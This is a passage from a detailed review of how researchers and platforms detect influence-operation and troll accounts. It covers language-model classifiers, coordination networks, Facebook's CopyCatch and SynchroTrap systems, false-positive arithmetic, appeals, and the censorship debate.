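Their own system adds four adapters to a smaller model. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one job while the rest of the model stays fixed. One learned from expert notes on how trolls express approval and blame, two learned to recognise propaganda and its techniques, and the fourth learned the detection task itself. With five examples, the best version scored 0.72, and the fully trained system scored 0.89.

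The system also highlights the words behind each decision, which helps investigators check its results. In a post from the Internet Research Agency, it highlighted "leaders of the gangs" and "provocations". It also wrongly flagged a genuine user because of phrases such as "human civilization" in a post about geopolitics. Tian and colleagues attribute this error to an overlap in political topics.

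They also found that the system relied on different adapters for different campaigns, which they read as evidence of different national doctrines. That is a lot to infer from so few accounts, since one of the Russian campaigns had only 31 trolls.

The most demanding recent test is *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used five campaigns from the Seckin collection, with its topic-matched control accounts. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B judged each account's posts without labelled examples, and the researchers classified an account as part of the operation if the model flagged most of its posts. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, so the baseline is random guessing.

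| Campaign | Operation accounts | Control accounts | Random guessing | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 219 | 242 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| UAE | 3,337 | 6,635 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Iran | 543 | 3,291 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Russia | 2,830 | 20,961 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| China | 537 | 28,445 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Average | | | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The model did better than chance on every campaign, but not by enough to be useful on its own. Its highest score was on the Egyptian campaign, where nearly half the accounts belonged to the operation. Relative to chance, it did best on the Chinese campaign. The test sets held only a tenth of the accounts, including about 22 operation accounts for Egypt, so small differences in score mean little.

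Showing the model an account's whole timeline at once worked even worse, with an average of 0.29. This may be partly because the instructions described ordinary accounts as also posting about personal and unrelated subjects, and operation accounts as usually single-minded. The Russian trolls who shared music links would have seemed ordinary by that description.

Adding the model's answers to a program that looked for unusual timing raised its average from 0.65 to 0.72, so the answers contained some information that posting times did not. Stronger models than gpt-oss-120B now exist and might do better.

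Language models can also help characterise an operation after it has been detected. Burghardt, Chen and Lerman (2024), in *Large Language Models Reveal Information Operation Goals, Tactics, and Narrative Frames*, used GPT-3.5 to analyse 126 operations that others had already identified. The model's interpretations sometimes differed from human ones. The study does not show that the model could have found the operations itself.

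### Topic or deception?

A content classifier can mistakenly learn a campaign's topic, much as bot detectors often learned how researchers had gathered the accounts. If an operation's accounts all discuss Xinjiang and the control accounts mostly discuss football, the classifier can separate them by the word "Xinjiang" alone. It would score very well, but it would also flag journalists who cover the region.

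The choice of control accounts decides which of these shortcuts are available.

| Control accounts | What a classifier could learn instead of deception | Where researchers used them |
|---|---|---|
| Random users | Whether a post is about politics | Alizadeh and colleagues |
| People who follow politicians | Which causes and people the campaign favours | Alizadeh and colleagues |
| Accounts that used the operation's hashtags, with only their posts on the topic | That posts on other subjects come from trolls | Several earlier collections |
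| Accounts that used the operation's hashtags on the same days, with their other posts from those days | How much of each account's history the data include | Seckin and colleagues |

A third shortcut is topic. Operators post filler on unrelated subjects, so if the control accounts' posts are all about the election, a classifier can learn to attribute any post about cooking to a troll. Seckin and colleagues collected the controls' unrelated posts partly to remove this difference.

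Alizadeh's comments suggest that topic explains part of the 2020 results. He said the Venezuelan trolls always talked about politics, and they were the easiest to find. The 99% may therefore partly reflect how rarely Americans retweet the same few people. The Russian trolls were the hardest to find, and he described them as good at imitating politically engaged Americans.

The Llama 2 experiments support the same conclusion. Luceri and colleagues' highest-scoring fine-tuned model, with an AUC of 0.91, received only a list of the hashtags, websites and accounts that each user had mentioned, not the text of the tweets. That list roughly describes the user's interests. An operation may have distinctive hashtags, so this does not prove that the model learned only topics, but the model reached that score without any data on how trolls write.

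One remedy is to remove the clues that belong only to one campaign. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* does this for web domains with a simple ratio:

ratio for a domain = (its share of all domains the operation shared) / (its share of all domains the ordinary users shared)

Suppose a site accounts for 2% of the domains in an operation's posts and 0.1% of those in ordinary users' posts. Its ratio is 20. If the researcher sets the limit at 10, the program ignores that site and has to learn from sites that ordinary users also share. A lower limit removes more of the campaign's own material. Websites that the operators built themselves are removed first, although they are often the best clue to that particular campaign. The method is therefore much better suited to finding new operations than to finding the rest of a known one.

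A classifier that uses only the content of individual posts must treat two identical posts alike, even if a troll wrote one and a sincere supporter wrote the other. Better controls and fewer giveaway links cannot solve this problem. Averaging over an account's posts helps only if the troll's posts as a whole differ from the supporter's.

Content classifiers do not always recognise an operation's posts. Schneider and colleagues found that their behavioural models repeatedly mistook three of the 99 Russian-linked Reddit accounts for ordinary users. When they read the accounts' posts, they saw no clear sign of state sponsorship either. Reddit may have identified the accounts from IP addresses or device records, or it may have been wrong about them.

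## Why is coordination detection hard to run on a whole platform?

Content classifiers tend to miss accounts whose posts look ordinary one at a time, but a coordination network can expose them. The network depends on comparing accounts with one another, whereas a classifier can judge each post by itself. This difference hardly matters for a few thousand accounts. On a platform with hundreds of millions, it affects how much computation the search takes, how many false matches it produces, which settings to choose and how much work is left for analysts.

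### The cost of comparing every pair

A set of n accounts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand accounts make about 500,000 pairs and a million make about 500 billion. If a platform doubles in size, a program that compares every pair must make about four times as many comparisons, while a classifier that processes each post once has only twice as many posts to process.

Comparing two short lists of links takes a computer far less time than running a large language model on a post, so coordination detection can sometimes take less computing than a classifier. A group of machines that compares a billion pairs a second would compare every pair among a million accounts in just over eight minutes. But Facebook already had more than 600 million daily users when *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described one of its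 detection systems. Comparing every pair of those users would take the same machines nearly six years.

To avoid comparing accounts that have nothing in common, a program can list the accounts that shared each item and compare only those on the same list. The amount of computation then depends on how popular the items are. If ten accounts share each of 10,000 links, each link produces 45 pairs, for a total of 450,000. If 100,000 accounts use the same hashtag once instead, the number of actions is the same, but they produce about 5 billion pairs.

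The most popular items therefore take the most computation, although they are the weakest evidence of coordination. Weber and Neumann give the example of #auspol, a hashtag that people interested in Australian politics use repeatedly because it defines the subject. A researcher can usually drop such items and lose little, unless an operation is trying to make a hashtag trend, as the Turkish bots were.

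Weber and Neumann attribute most of the computation in their method to comparing accounts in pairs. They suggest shorter time windows or stricter rules about which posts to collect, but either can miss part of an operation. Removing the overlap between time windows is a safer way to reduce computation, since it hardly changed Panayiotou and colleagues' results. Overlapping windows greatly increase the number of networks a program has to build and search.

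Many researchers compare only the busiest accounts. Mannocci and colleagues warn in their survey that some studies analyse as little as 1% of the data, which limits their reliability. That figure is slightly misleading, because one of the studies it refers to, *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), kept the 1% of users who had retweeted most, and those users had posted 39% of all the tweets. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), which also covers that election, gives their number as 10,782. Comparing every pair of them takes about 58 million comparisons, one ten-thousandth of the about 580 billion needed for all of the roughly 1.08 million users.

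Keeping only the busiest accounts works well for studying who dominates a debate, but poorly for finding operations that use many quiet accounts. The accounts that Linvill traced to X's bot farm had posted only two or three times each, so such a rule would have excluded them all. The busiest accounts are also the most likely to resemble one another by chance, as Silva and colleagues showed with their null model.

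### Chance matches

Suppose a similarity threshold is so strict that only one in 100 million pairs of unrelated accounts passes it. It would still create about 5,000 false links among a million accounts, and about 50 million among 100 million accounts.

The 5,000 false links are easy to remove. If they fall at random, nearly all of them join two accounts that have no other links. They would also form about 50 groups of three accounts and perhaps one group of four. Ignoring every group with fewer than five accounts would filter out almost all of the false links.

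That remedy stops working as the platform grows. At 100 million accounts, the average account has one false link. In a random network, chance links begin to join accounts into one enormous group at this point. At 200 million accounts, that group would contain about 80% of accounts, and any real operation would be lost inside it. A threshold that worked well on a sample can therefore fail on the whole platform, even if accounts behave the same way.

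Demanding stronger evidence reduces false links, and the amount needed grows slowly with the number of accounts. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 10,000 chance of some rare coincidence, such as sharing an obscure link within the same hour. If coincidences are independent, the chance of three is one in a trillion, which gives less than one expected false link among a million accounts. Requiring a fourth keeps the expected number below one among 100 million accounts. This helps with accounts that post a lot, but accounts that post only two or three times can never supply that much evidence.

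However, real coincidences are seldom independent. Two fans of a singer who have both shared one obscure link will probably both share the next one too, and the null model doesn't account for common interests.

The null model would also need far more computing on a whole platform. With 100,000 random draws, the smallest p-value it can produce is about 1 in 100,000, and a cut-off at that level could leave up to 5 million false links among a million accounts. Reaching a p-value of one in a trillion by random draws would take about a trillion draws for each combination of activity levels.

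### Settings that suit only one dataset

Researchers usually choose similarity thresholds arbitrarily, according to the survey by Mannocci and colleagues. No standard threshold works everywhere because the spread of similarities differs between datasets and types of action, so somebody has to examine each case.

Keeping a fixed percentage of the strongest ties, as Pacheco and colleagues did in some of their tests, does not solve the problem on a large platform, because the number of ties grows with the platform while the size of the operation does not. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 1% of all pairs have some tie. That makes 5 billion ties, and the strongest 0.5% amount to 25 million. An operation of 1,000 accounts can have at most about 500,000 ties among its members, so at least 98% of the ties kept would involve an account outside the operation.

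Some researchers connect two accounts only if one is among the other's k most similar accounts. This keeps the number of ties in proportion to the number of accounts, but it can connect accounts that are not very similar. The best value of k also differs from one network to another.

Weber and Neumann use a rule that depends on the shape of each group. Their program starts with the strongest tie in a community and keeps adding the next strongest tie connected to it, stopping when the average strength falls past a set limit. The researcher still has to choose that limit.

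The two studies of the 2019 British election raised the threshold step by step until the network fell apart, which gave each account a coordination score without relying on a single threshold. But listing the coordinated accounts still requires a cut-off score. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) used the median, about 0.8, and labelled 5,438 accounts as coordinated. A median puts about half of the accounts above the cut-off, whether the election attracted a large operation or none. That is reasonable for comparing more and less coordinated users in a study of toxic language, but a platform could hardly suspend people on that basis.

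Time windows raise the same difficulty because no single window suits both the fast and slow operations on a platform. Longer windows also take more computation because they allow more pairs to match. Cao and colleagues found that daily jobs on Facebook's machines took longer as they widened the window from ten minutes to five hours.

### Groups that somebody has to interpret

A classifier gives each account a label or a score, which a platform's software can act on directly. Coordination detection usually produces groups of accounts, and an analyst has to work out what each group is. For this reason, Mannocci and colleagues consider network methods better for understanding coordination and machine learning better for quick, large-scale decisions in their survey. They recommend machine learning only "with due caution", partly because many machine learning methods divide accounts sharply into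 coordinated and uncoordinated ones.

The British election study shows why the analyst is necessary. The groups it found closely resembled the country's political landscape, and later work on toxicity describes Labour and Conservative clusters. The method worked as intended, since people who support the same party do retweet the same posts. A platform that automatically suspended strongly coordinated groups could have silenced supporters of both main parties during an election.

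Combining several types of action does not explain the groups either, and it can add to their number. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of combining actions. Searching all the types together kept nearly all the groups found from single types and uncovered others, which leaves more for people to check. The strictest approach, which counts accounts as coordinated only if they coordinate in every type of action, may find only a few groups.

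According to the same study, unsupervised machine-learning methods often produce groups that are hard to explain. This is a practical problem because a platform may have to justify a takedown to the people it has suspended. When accounts are grouped by the links they share, an analyst can at least list those links.

### Searching for fake Likes

Facebook was running unsupervised detection across its whole service by 2013. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that searched for fake Likes on Facebook Pages. Sellers of Likes use the same accounts for many customers because accounts are hard to obtain, and the program relied on this reuse.

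The program looks for a group of users who all liked most of the same Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a short period. That period can differ from Page to Page, so a seller who uses the same accounts to promote one Page in January and another in July could still be detected.

Finding such groups exactly is what computer scientists call NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that handles every large case efficiently. Facebook's program settles for an approximate search:

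1. It picks Likes at random as starting points, up to 5,000 of them in the tests. Each one supplies a Page and a time.
2. For each starting point, it finds users who liked that Page at about that time. If there are too many, it takes a random sample.
3. It looks for other Pages that these users also liked at about the same time as one another, and adds them to a description of the group.
4. It goes through all the users again, keeps those who fit the description, adjusts the Pages and times, and repeats the process a fixed number of times.

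The method needs fewer checks because it compares users with descriptions of possible groups instead of with one another. With 5,000 starting descriptions, a billion users require 5 trillion checks in each round. Comparing every pair of users would require 500 quadrillion, or 100,000 times as many.

Beutel and colleagues tested the program on up to 10.4 billion Likes, using a system of more than 1,000 machines. The running time only about doubled when the data grew more than tenfold.

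A random search can miss groups, so the researchers ran it 20 times from new starting points. After the eleventh run, on average only 13% of the users caught were new, which suggests that the program had found most of what it could. They also planted 20 attacks in an artificial network with 410 million connections. A single run caught nearly all the accounts in the larger attacks and wrongly flagged nobody, but it did poorly on the smallest attacks, which had 50 users and 25 Pages.

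Facebook's staff then investigated 22 randomly chosen groups from the real service and found that all 22 had gained their Likes by deceit, though a sample this small cannot exclude the possibility that about one group in eight was innocent. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. A search limited to fake accounts would have missed the other 17, which involved genuine users' accounts that attackers had mostly taken over through malicious browser extensions.

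Sellers who know the rules can stay just below the limits, but this slows them down. Beutel and colleagues give an example with invented settings, in which the program flags any 20 accounts that like the same five Pages, if the likes on each Page fall within a week. A seller with 1,000 accounts could have all of them like the same four Pages. After that, no more than 19 of them could like any new Page in a week without being flagged, or about three a day.

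### Comparing only accounts that share an address or a target

Cao and colleagues' SynchroTrap system covers more kinds of behaviour. They observed that attackers have limited machines and often face customer deadlines, so their accounts tend to act at about the same time, from the same IP addresses or on the same targets. SynchroTrap counts two actions as a match only if they share an address or target and fall within a set period, such as an hour. It then measures what fraction of two accounts' actions match over a week.

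Comparing only accounts that share an IP address removes most of the comparisons. Suppose a million accounts are spread evenly over 10,000 IP addresses. Each address has 100 accounts and 4,950 pairs, so there are about 50 million pairs in total instead of 500 billion.

Real accounts are spread much less evenly across IP addresses. On one day, some addresses had more than 100,000 Facebook users, which again means 5 billion pairs per address. The computers handling those addresses could have taken days. Cao and colleagues therefore processed the day in overlapping slices. With a one-hour matching period, each slice lasts two hours and a new one starts every hour, so any two matching actions fall together in at least one slice. If a slice contains a tenth of the users, comparing them takes about a hundredth of the time.

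The system also saves each day's counts and adds them up at the end of the week, so it never has to process the whole week at once. It then removes pairs below a similarity threshold and treats each set of accounts that remain connected as a group. Cao and colleagues chose this simple definition of a group because widely used programs for dividing networks took many hours on only a few million accounts.

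On 200 machines, the daily jobs took a few hours, the weekly totals took up to about 15 hours, and the final grouping took less than two. In August 2013 the system found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts in total. Facebook's security team checked random samples by hand.

| Activity | What accounts had in common | Campaigns | Accounts found | Share of sample confirmed as malicious | Accounts that Facebook's other systems had also found |
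|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 12,000 |
| Uploading photos | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No earlier system |
| Liking Pages | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 175,000 |
| Following on Instagram | Account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 66,000 |
| Installing apps | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No earlier system |

The last column matters most for comparing methods. Facebook's other systems mainly looked for sudden changes in an account's activity, and they had missed at least 70% of these accounts wherever a comparison was possible. SynchroTrap caught a fairly large share of what the others found, but not all of it. Precision on a checked sample also doesn't measure how many accounts every system missed.

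Facebook achieved this precision partly by discarding any group with fewer than 200 accounts. It chose this cut-off because its security team had found that nearly all the accounts in larger groups were malicious. The cut-off also removes small groups that arise by chance. But of the six networks that Twitter removed in 2022, only the pro-China network had more than 200 accounts.

Tuning was easier for Facebook than for an academic team because Facebook's staff could watch the rate of false alarms and adjust the settings until the rate was acceptable. The effect of each setting is predictable, as a longer matching period makes accounts look more alike and a higher threshold flags fewer of them. Cao and colleagues do not reveal the settings because doing so would help attackers.

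Some attackers will try to avoid detection by spreading their actions over more time or more addresses. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on what such attackers could do from one address, but the limit is too high to be reassuring. With hourly matching periods over a week, it allows a 50-digit number of accounts. Attackers would run out of accounts long before that, so the practical protection comes from the extra time or addresses they need to spread out.

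SynchroTrap is an unsupervised method that does not work in real time. Cao and colleagues therefore proposed using the accounts it finds as labelled examples to train supervised classifiers that do.

### Principle, engineering or outsiders' resources?

The amount of computation is an engineering problem, and Facebook had solved it for several kinds of abuse by 2014. The survey by Mannocci and colleagues lists approximate algorithms, sampling and incremental updates among the possible solutions for future research. Facebook's two systems already used all three, though the survey cites neither.

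Other unsupervised methods avoid comparing every pair of accounts. Some group similar posts as they arrive and flag groups that grow suspiciously fast. A statistical model by Smith and others groups the accounts themselves. Another method compares the number of accounts created each day with the recent average. Given access to the creation dates, it could have detected the batches of new Threads accounts in Taiwan.

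For outsiders, the bigger obstacle is usually access to data. A university can rent 200 machines for a few hours, but it cannot get the IP addresses that let SynchroTrap skip most comparisons and gave it evidence that operators cannot easily hide. Outsiders can apply the same shortcuts to public targets, such as links, hashtags and reposted posts, but only on the part of the platform they can collect, and without a security team to tell them which groups are malicious.

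Unrelated accounts sometimes behave alike by chance, so a small, brief operation may be impossible to distinguish from coincidence, however much computing the platform has. A dozen accounts that each post a few times may not stand out among hundreds of millions, though a large group that acts together for weeks will. Private signals help platforms detect smaller operations, because two accounts share a phone much less often than they share a link.

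The hardest problem to solve by engineering is interpreting why accounts behave alike, and Facebook's results do not show that anyone has solved it for politics. Both systems caught spam, fake Likes and similar abuse. It takes little interpretation to judge two hundred accounts that upload diet-pill advertisements from the same few IP addresses, but two hundred accounts that share the same articles about a candidate may be an influence operation or a local party branch, and their similarity alone cannot settle which. Influence operators also have more freedom than a seller of Likes to spread out their activity, because they need not meet a customer's deadline and some campaigns have run for years.

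## How many genuine users would a detector flag?

Bot detectors, coordination networks and content classifiers all flag some genuine users. The number they flag on a real platform depends heavily on how rare operation accounts are there, and a good test-set score can hide this.

### The arithmetic of rare accounts

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) belong to an operation. A detector catches 90% of the operation's accounts and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts. It flags 900 of the operation's accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so its precision is about 8% (900 of 10,890 flagged accounts).

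A researcher who tested the same detector on a sample split evenly between operation and ordinary accounts would see a precision of 99%. The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

| Share of accounts in an operation | Guilty accounts flagged per million | Innocent accounts flagged per million | Precision |
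|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |

Nobody knows what share of a whole platform's accounts are run by influence operations, and the share differs from topic to topic. If it is 0.1%, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for even half its flags to be correct, and 0.01% for nine in ten to be correct.

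Small tests can't establish rates that low. The Egyptian and Emirati campaign in Seckin and colleagues' collection has 370 control accounts. If a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, at 95% confidence. On the imaginary platform, that rate would mean a precision of about 10%.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the effect outside social media, in datasets that researchers build by running a detector over a pool of candidates and keeping whatever it accepts. A practitioner judging by two pools in which true cases were common would have expected a precision of 0.955 in a third pool where they were rare, but the measured precision was 0.183. Bayes' theorem predicted the precision in all three pools to within 3.3%. Researchers rarely notice the problem because they can't identify the false positives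 by looking only at what the detector accepted.

Coordination analysis on Twitter also became less precise when legitimate communities made up more of the test data. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to judge whole communities instead of single accounts, using measurements of coordination networks such as their size and how densely accounts were connected. On campaigns it had not seen in training, its weekly precision was 0.60 with three legitimate communities for every operation, and 0.28 with nine. Part of the drop may be because the classifier trained on fewer campaigns in the second test. But legitimate communities on a real platform outnumber operations by far more than nine to one.

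Some detectors have false-positive rates well above 1%. For *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) ran Botometer on accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018, it classed 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots at the usual cut-off of 0.5. In May 2019, it misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. By then the figure for Congress had fallen to 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added politicians to the training data. These were early versions of Botometer, and prominent people are not typical users.

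Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a study that had concluded that up to 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots. Using the same cut-off 20 months later, they classified 51.8% of 521,991 followers as bots. They then read through the activity of 109 flagged accounts and found no social bots. They defined social bots as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion, so a troll who typed every post would not count. They argue that the figures are unreliable because choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming how common bots are, which is what such studies set out to measure.

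### Who gets flagged

False positives fall mostly on people who behave a little like an operation, but the calculation treats every innocent account as equally likely to be flagged. Suppose 5% of innocent accounts are politically active and the detector never flags the others. With an overall false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag one in five of those politically active accounts.

Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which their classifier most often mistook a legitimate community for an influence operation. On three of those days, politicians had retweeted one another and used the same hashtags. Members of Congress were reacting to the 2019 State of the Union address on one day and to the president's declaration of a national emergency that month on another, and British members of parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday on the third. The researchers could not explain the errors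 on the other seven days, which had little coordinated activity of any kind.

Organised campaigns by genuine users are the hardest case, because their members actually coordinate. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues score groups by their degree of coordination. A group with a score of 0.9 stays largely intact when only the strongest 10% of ties remain.

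The Labour and Conservative groups each had a tightly coordinated core and a much larger number of loosely coordinated users. Members of the Scottish National Party's group were only mildly coordinated, and the most coordinated of them had few ties with one another. The highest scores belonged to small campaigns:

- Opponents of the "loan charge", a tax on people whose employers had paid them through loans, scored about 0.9.
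- Backto60, a campaign for women born in the 1950s who lost out when the state pension age rose, scored about 0.8.
- A group that attacked Labour over antisemitism scored about 0.55, but its members were closely connected.

A detector that ranked groups by coordination would therefore have put a tax protest first. Nizzoli and colleagues found some evidence that Backto60 was genuine, because Twitter had suspended fewer of its more coordinated members. That evidence is weak, since Twitter might have missed a well-run operation. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot tell authentic coordination from inauthentic. Bot scores did not help, as they were almost unrelated to coordination.

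A yes-or-no label encourages people to confuse "highly coordinated" with "guilty". Treating coordination as a scale makes that confusion harder, but it does not reduce the number of genuine users near the top.

### Error rates that platforms publish

Published error rates mostly cover the enforcement of all of a platform's rules, so they are only a rough guide to takedowns of influence operations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake. Both figures can be right because most posts don't break any rules, so mistakes that affect a tiny share of posts can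 still make up a much larger share of removals.

Meta estimates precision by having people label samples of the content it removes, and acknowledges that the labellers sometimes make mistakes (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Labelling is also easier than investigating coordination, because a labeller can usually compare one post with one rule.

In its report for the European Union covering April to September, X said its automated systems suspended about 80 million accounts for platform manipulation and spam, while staff acting on user reports suspended about 19,000. Users appealed against about 237,000 suspensions of all kinds, and X reversed about 59,000 of them, or 25%.

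X treats appeals as an indicator of its error rate, but they are a poor one because many suspended users don't appeal. A spammer with thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal each suspension, and a genuine user may give up or open a new account. Reversals equal less than 0.1% of suspensions, but that figure misses genuine users who never appealed. The 25% of appeals that succeeded is also a poor estimate, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

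Appeals on other platforms have the same weakness. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that in the second half of 2025 TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions it reconsidered and YouTube 9.6%. TikTok is unlikely to have made five times as many mistakes, so the rates probably also reflect how each company defines and handles complaints.

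### Reducing the harm from false positives

One way to handle so many false positives is to use scores only to decide which cases people examine first. Vargas and colleagues designed their classifier to supply evidence to human analysts and warn that forcing a yes-or-no decision would lead platforms to suspend legitimate users. If checking an account takes 15 minutes, checking all 10,890 flagged accounts in the example would take about 2,700 hours. A team with time for 500 accounts needs good precision only among the 500 highest scores, which a detector may achieve even if its overall precision is 8%.

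Reviewers make mistakes too. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that people who label accounts expect bots to be common and have a narrow idea of normal behaviour, so they mistake human-run accounts for bots. Some cases may also get no human review. Before launching an automated rule, X has people check each item in a sample of what it catches, but the rule may then act without anyone looking at the individual case.

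A second remedy is to require several independent signals. Suppose the detector in the example uses shared links, and a second detector with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate uses posting times. If their errors are independent, flagging only the accounts that both detect leaves 810 guilty accounts and about 100 innocent ones. Precision rises from 8% to 89%, but the platform misses another 90 guilty accounts.

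Signals are rarely independent, though. Party volunteers who share the same links also tend to post at the same times, for example during a televised debate. If the second detector flagged 30% of the innocent accounts that the first had flagged, about 3,000 would remain flagged and precision would be 21%.

*Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (Ng and Iamnitchi, 2023) tries to allow for shared interests by comparing people with their own community. The method groups accounts that use the same hashtags, then looks for pairs whose wording, timing and network position differ most from those of other pairs in the group. Two football fans would stand out only if they were unusually alike for football fans. The method assumes that most of each group behaves normally, so it could work poorly when an operation dominates a group. Ng and Iamnitchi recommend that people study the unusual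 accounts before calling them a campaign, since health promotion or legitimate politics can produce the same pattern.

*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* measures propaganda as well as coordination in the British election data. This gives evidence of harm that similarity alone cannot. But it also treats the style of people's political speech as evidence against them, and loaded language is common in sincere campaigning.

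A platform can also judge groups instead of single accounts, as Facebook did when SynchroTrap discarded groups of fewer than 200. The base-rate problem remains. If ten groups in 10,000 are operations, a detector with the same error rates would flag nine of them and about 100 innocent groups, which is again a precision of 8%. Analysts would have only 109 groups to examine instead of 10,890 accounts, with more evidence about each. But if they mistake a genuine group for an operation, the platform silences an entire campaign at once.

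Appeals are the last safeguard, and they work badly for suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under the Digital Services Act. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts by March 2026, of which more than 5,000 fell within its remit. It had reviewed the evidence in fewer than 150 of these, because the platforms had not supplied evidence for the rest. It disagreed with the platform in about 35% of the cases it reviewed. When a platform sends nothing, the centre decides for the user by default, but its decisions are not binding.

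The centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. An account suspended for coordination may have no such post, since each of its messages could be acceptable by itself. To contest the decision, the user would need to know which other accounts the platform had linked to theirs and why, but platforms withhold that information, partly to avoid helping real operators. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, has agreed for the first time to examine how Meta disables accounts, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

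### Censorship or action against deception?

Some critics see the search for influence operations as a way to suppress real opinion. In 2026 Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary for public diplomacy, leaked documents from the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had sent 15 tips to the Election Integrity Partnership in 2020. She said the documents proved the center had been "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy".

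DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replies that none of the tips included a request to censor anything, that 13 of them mentioned foreign state media, and that the platforms made their own decisions. If her account is right, the tips are poor evidence of censorship, although a message from a government office can pressure a company even if it contains no request.

Researchers' broader defence is that they look for deception, whatever the views involved. DiResta notes that her team at Stanford also investigated covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon. Both sides support exposing propaganda. Rogers welcomed X's takedown of August 2026 as a move towards exposing it, and DiResta replied that Stanford and the old Twitter used to do that.

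The defence is sound when investigators have established that the accounts are fake. It is weaker for detectors, because neither coordination networks nor content classifiers can show whether people are who they say they are. Someone who sincerely holds the views that a Russian operation promoted will resemble that operation's accounts more than someone who rejects them does, even if the researchers have no interest in anyone's politics.

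The errors may also fall unevenly on political parties. Nizzoli and colleagues tried fixed similarity thresholds on the British election data. A threshold of 0.9 left only six ties in the network. When they lowered it from 0.7 to 0.5, the Conservative group grew much more than Labour's or Backto60's. Twitter had also suspended a larger share of the Conservative accounts, though we can't tell from the data whether it had good reasons. A platform that applied one threshold to everybody could therefore unintentionally flag one party's supporters more often than another's.

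## Do content classifiers really find more than unsupervised methods?

Every detector flags some genuine users, so a fair comparison of two detectors measures how much of an operation each finds when both wrongly flag the same number of users. If content classifiers beat methods that search for coordination without labelled examples, as is commonly claimed, the advantage could come from the content they analyse or the labels they are trained on.

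Several studies change only one of these at a time. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) compared a classifier trained on how accounts act with classifiers trained on what they write. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) ran one model with and without labels. *IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2025) tested text classifiers and coordination networks on the same accounts. The table sorts the tests in these and earlier studies by evidence and labels.

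| | With labelled examples | Without labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Post classifiers (Alizadeh and colleagues); text classifiers tested by Schneider and colleagues, Ezzeddine and colleagues and Minici and colleagues | A language model judging posts (Liu and colleagues); suspicious hashtags (Smith and colleagues) |
| Behaviour | Sequences of actions (Schneider and colleagues; Ezzeddine and colleagues); patterns in coordination networks (Vargas and colleagues) | Posting times (Liu and colleagues); warning signs in accounts (Smith and colleagues); shared retweets (Pacheco and colleagues) |

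Coordination networks do not belong clearly in either row. When two accounts share the same link within a minute, the evidence includes both behaviour (the timing) and content (the link). Networks that combine several co-actions usually use both kinds of evidence.

The common claim compares the top-left cell of the table with the bottom-right cell. To explain why one method does better, a researcher also needs results from the other two cells.

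### Text classifiers and coordination networks on the same accounts

Minici and colleagues come closest to testing the claim directly. They took campaigns from the collection that Seckin and colleagues built, grouped them into six sets by country and ran several methods on each set. Three of the methods matter here:

- An unsupervised network, the fused one that Luceri and colleagues had tested on Twitter's archive, flagged the most central accounts.
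- A supervised version trained a random forest on labelled accounts' positions in the same network.
- A supervised text classifier used only the average embedding of each account's five most popular tweets.

The scores are macro-F1.

| Campaigns | Accounts | Share in the operation | Network without labels | Same network with labels | Text with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 9,242 | 35.7% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
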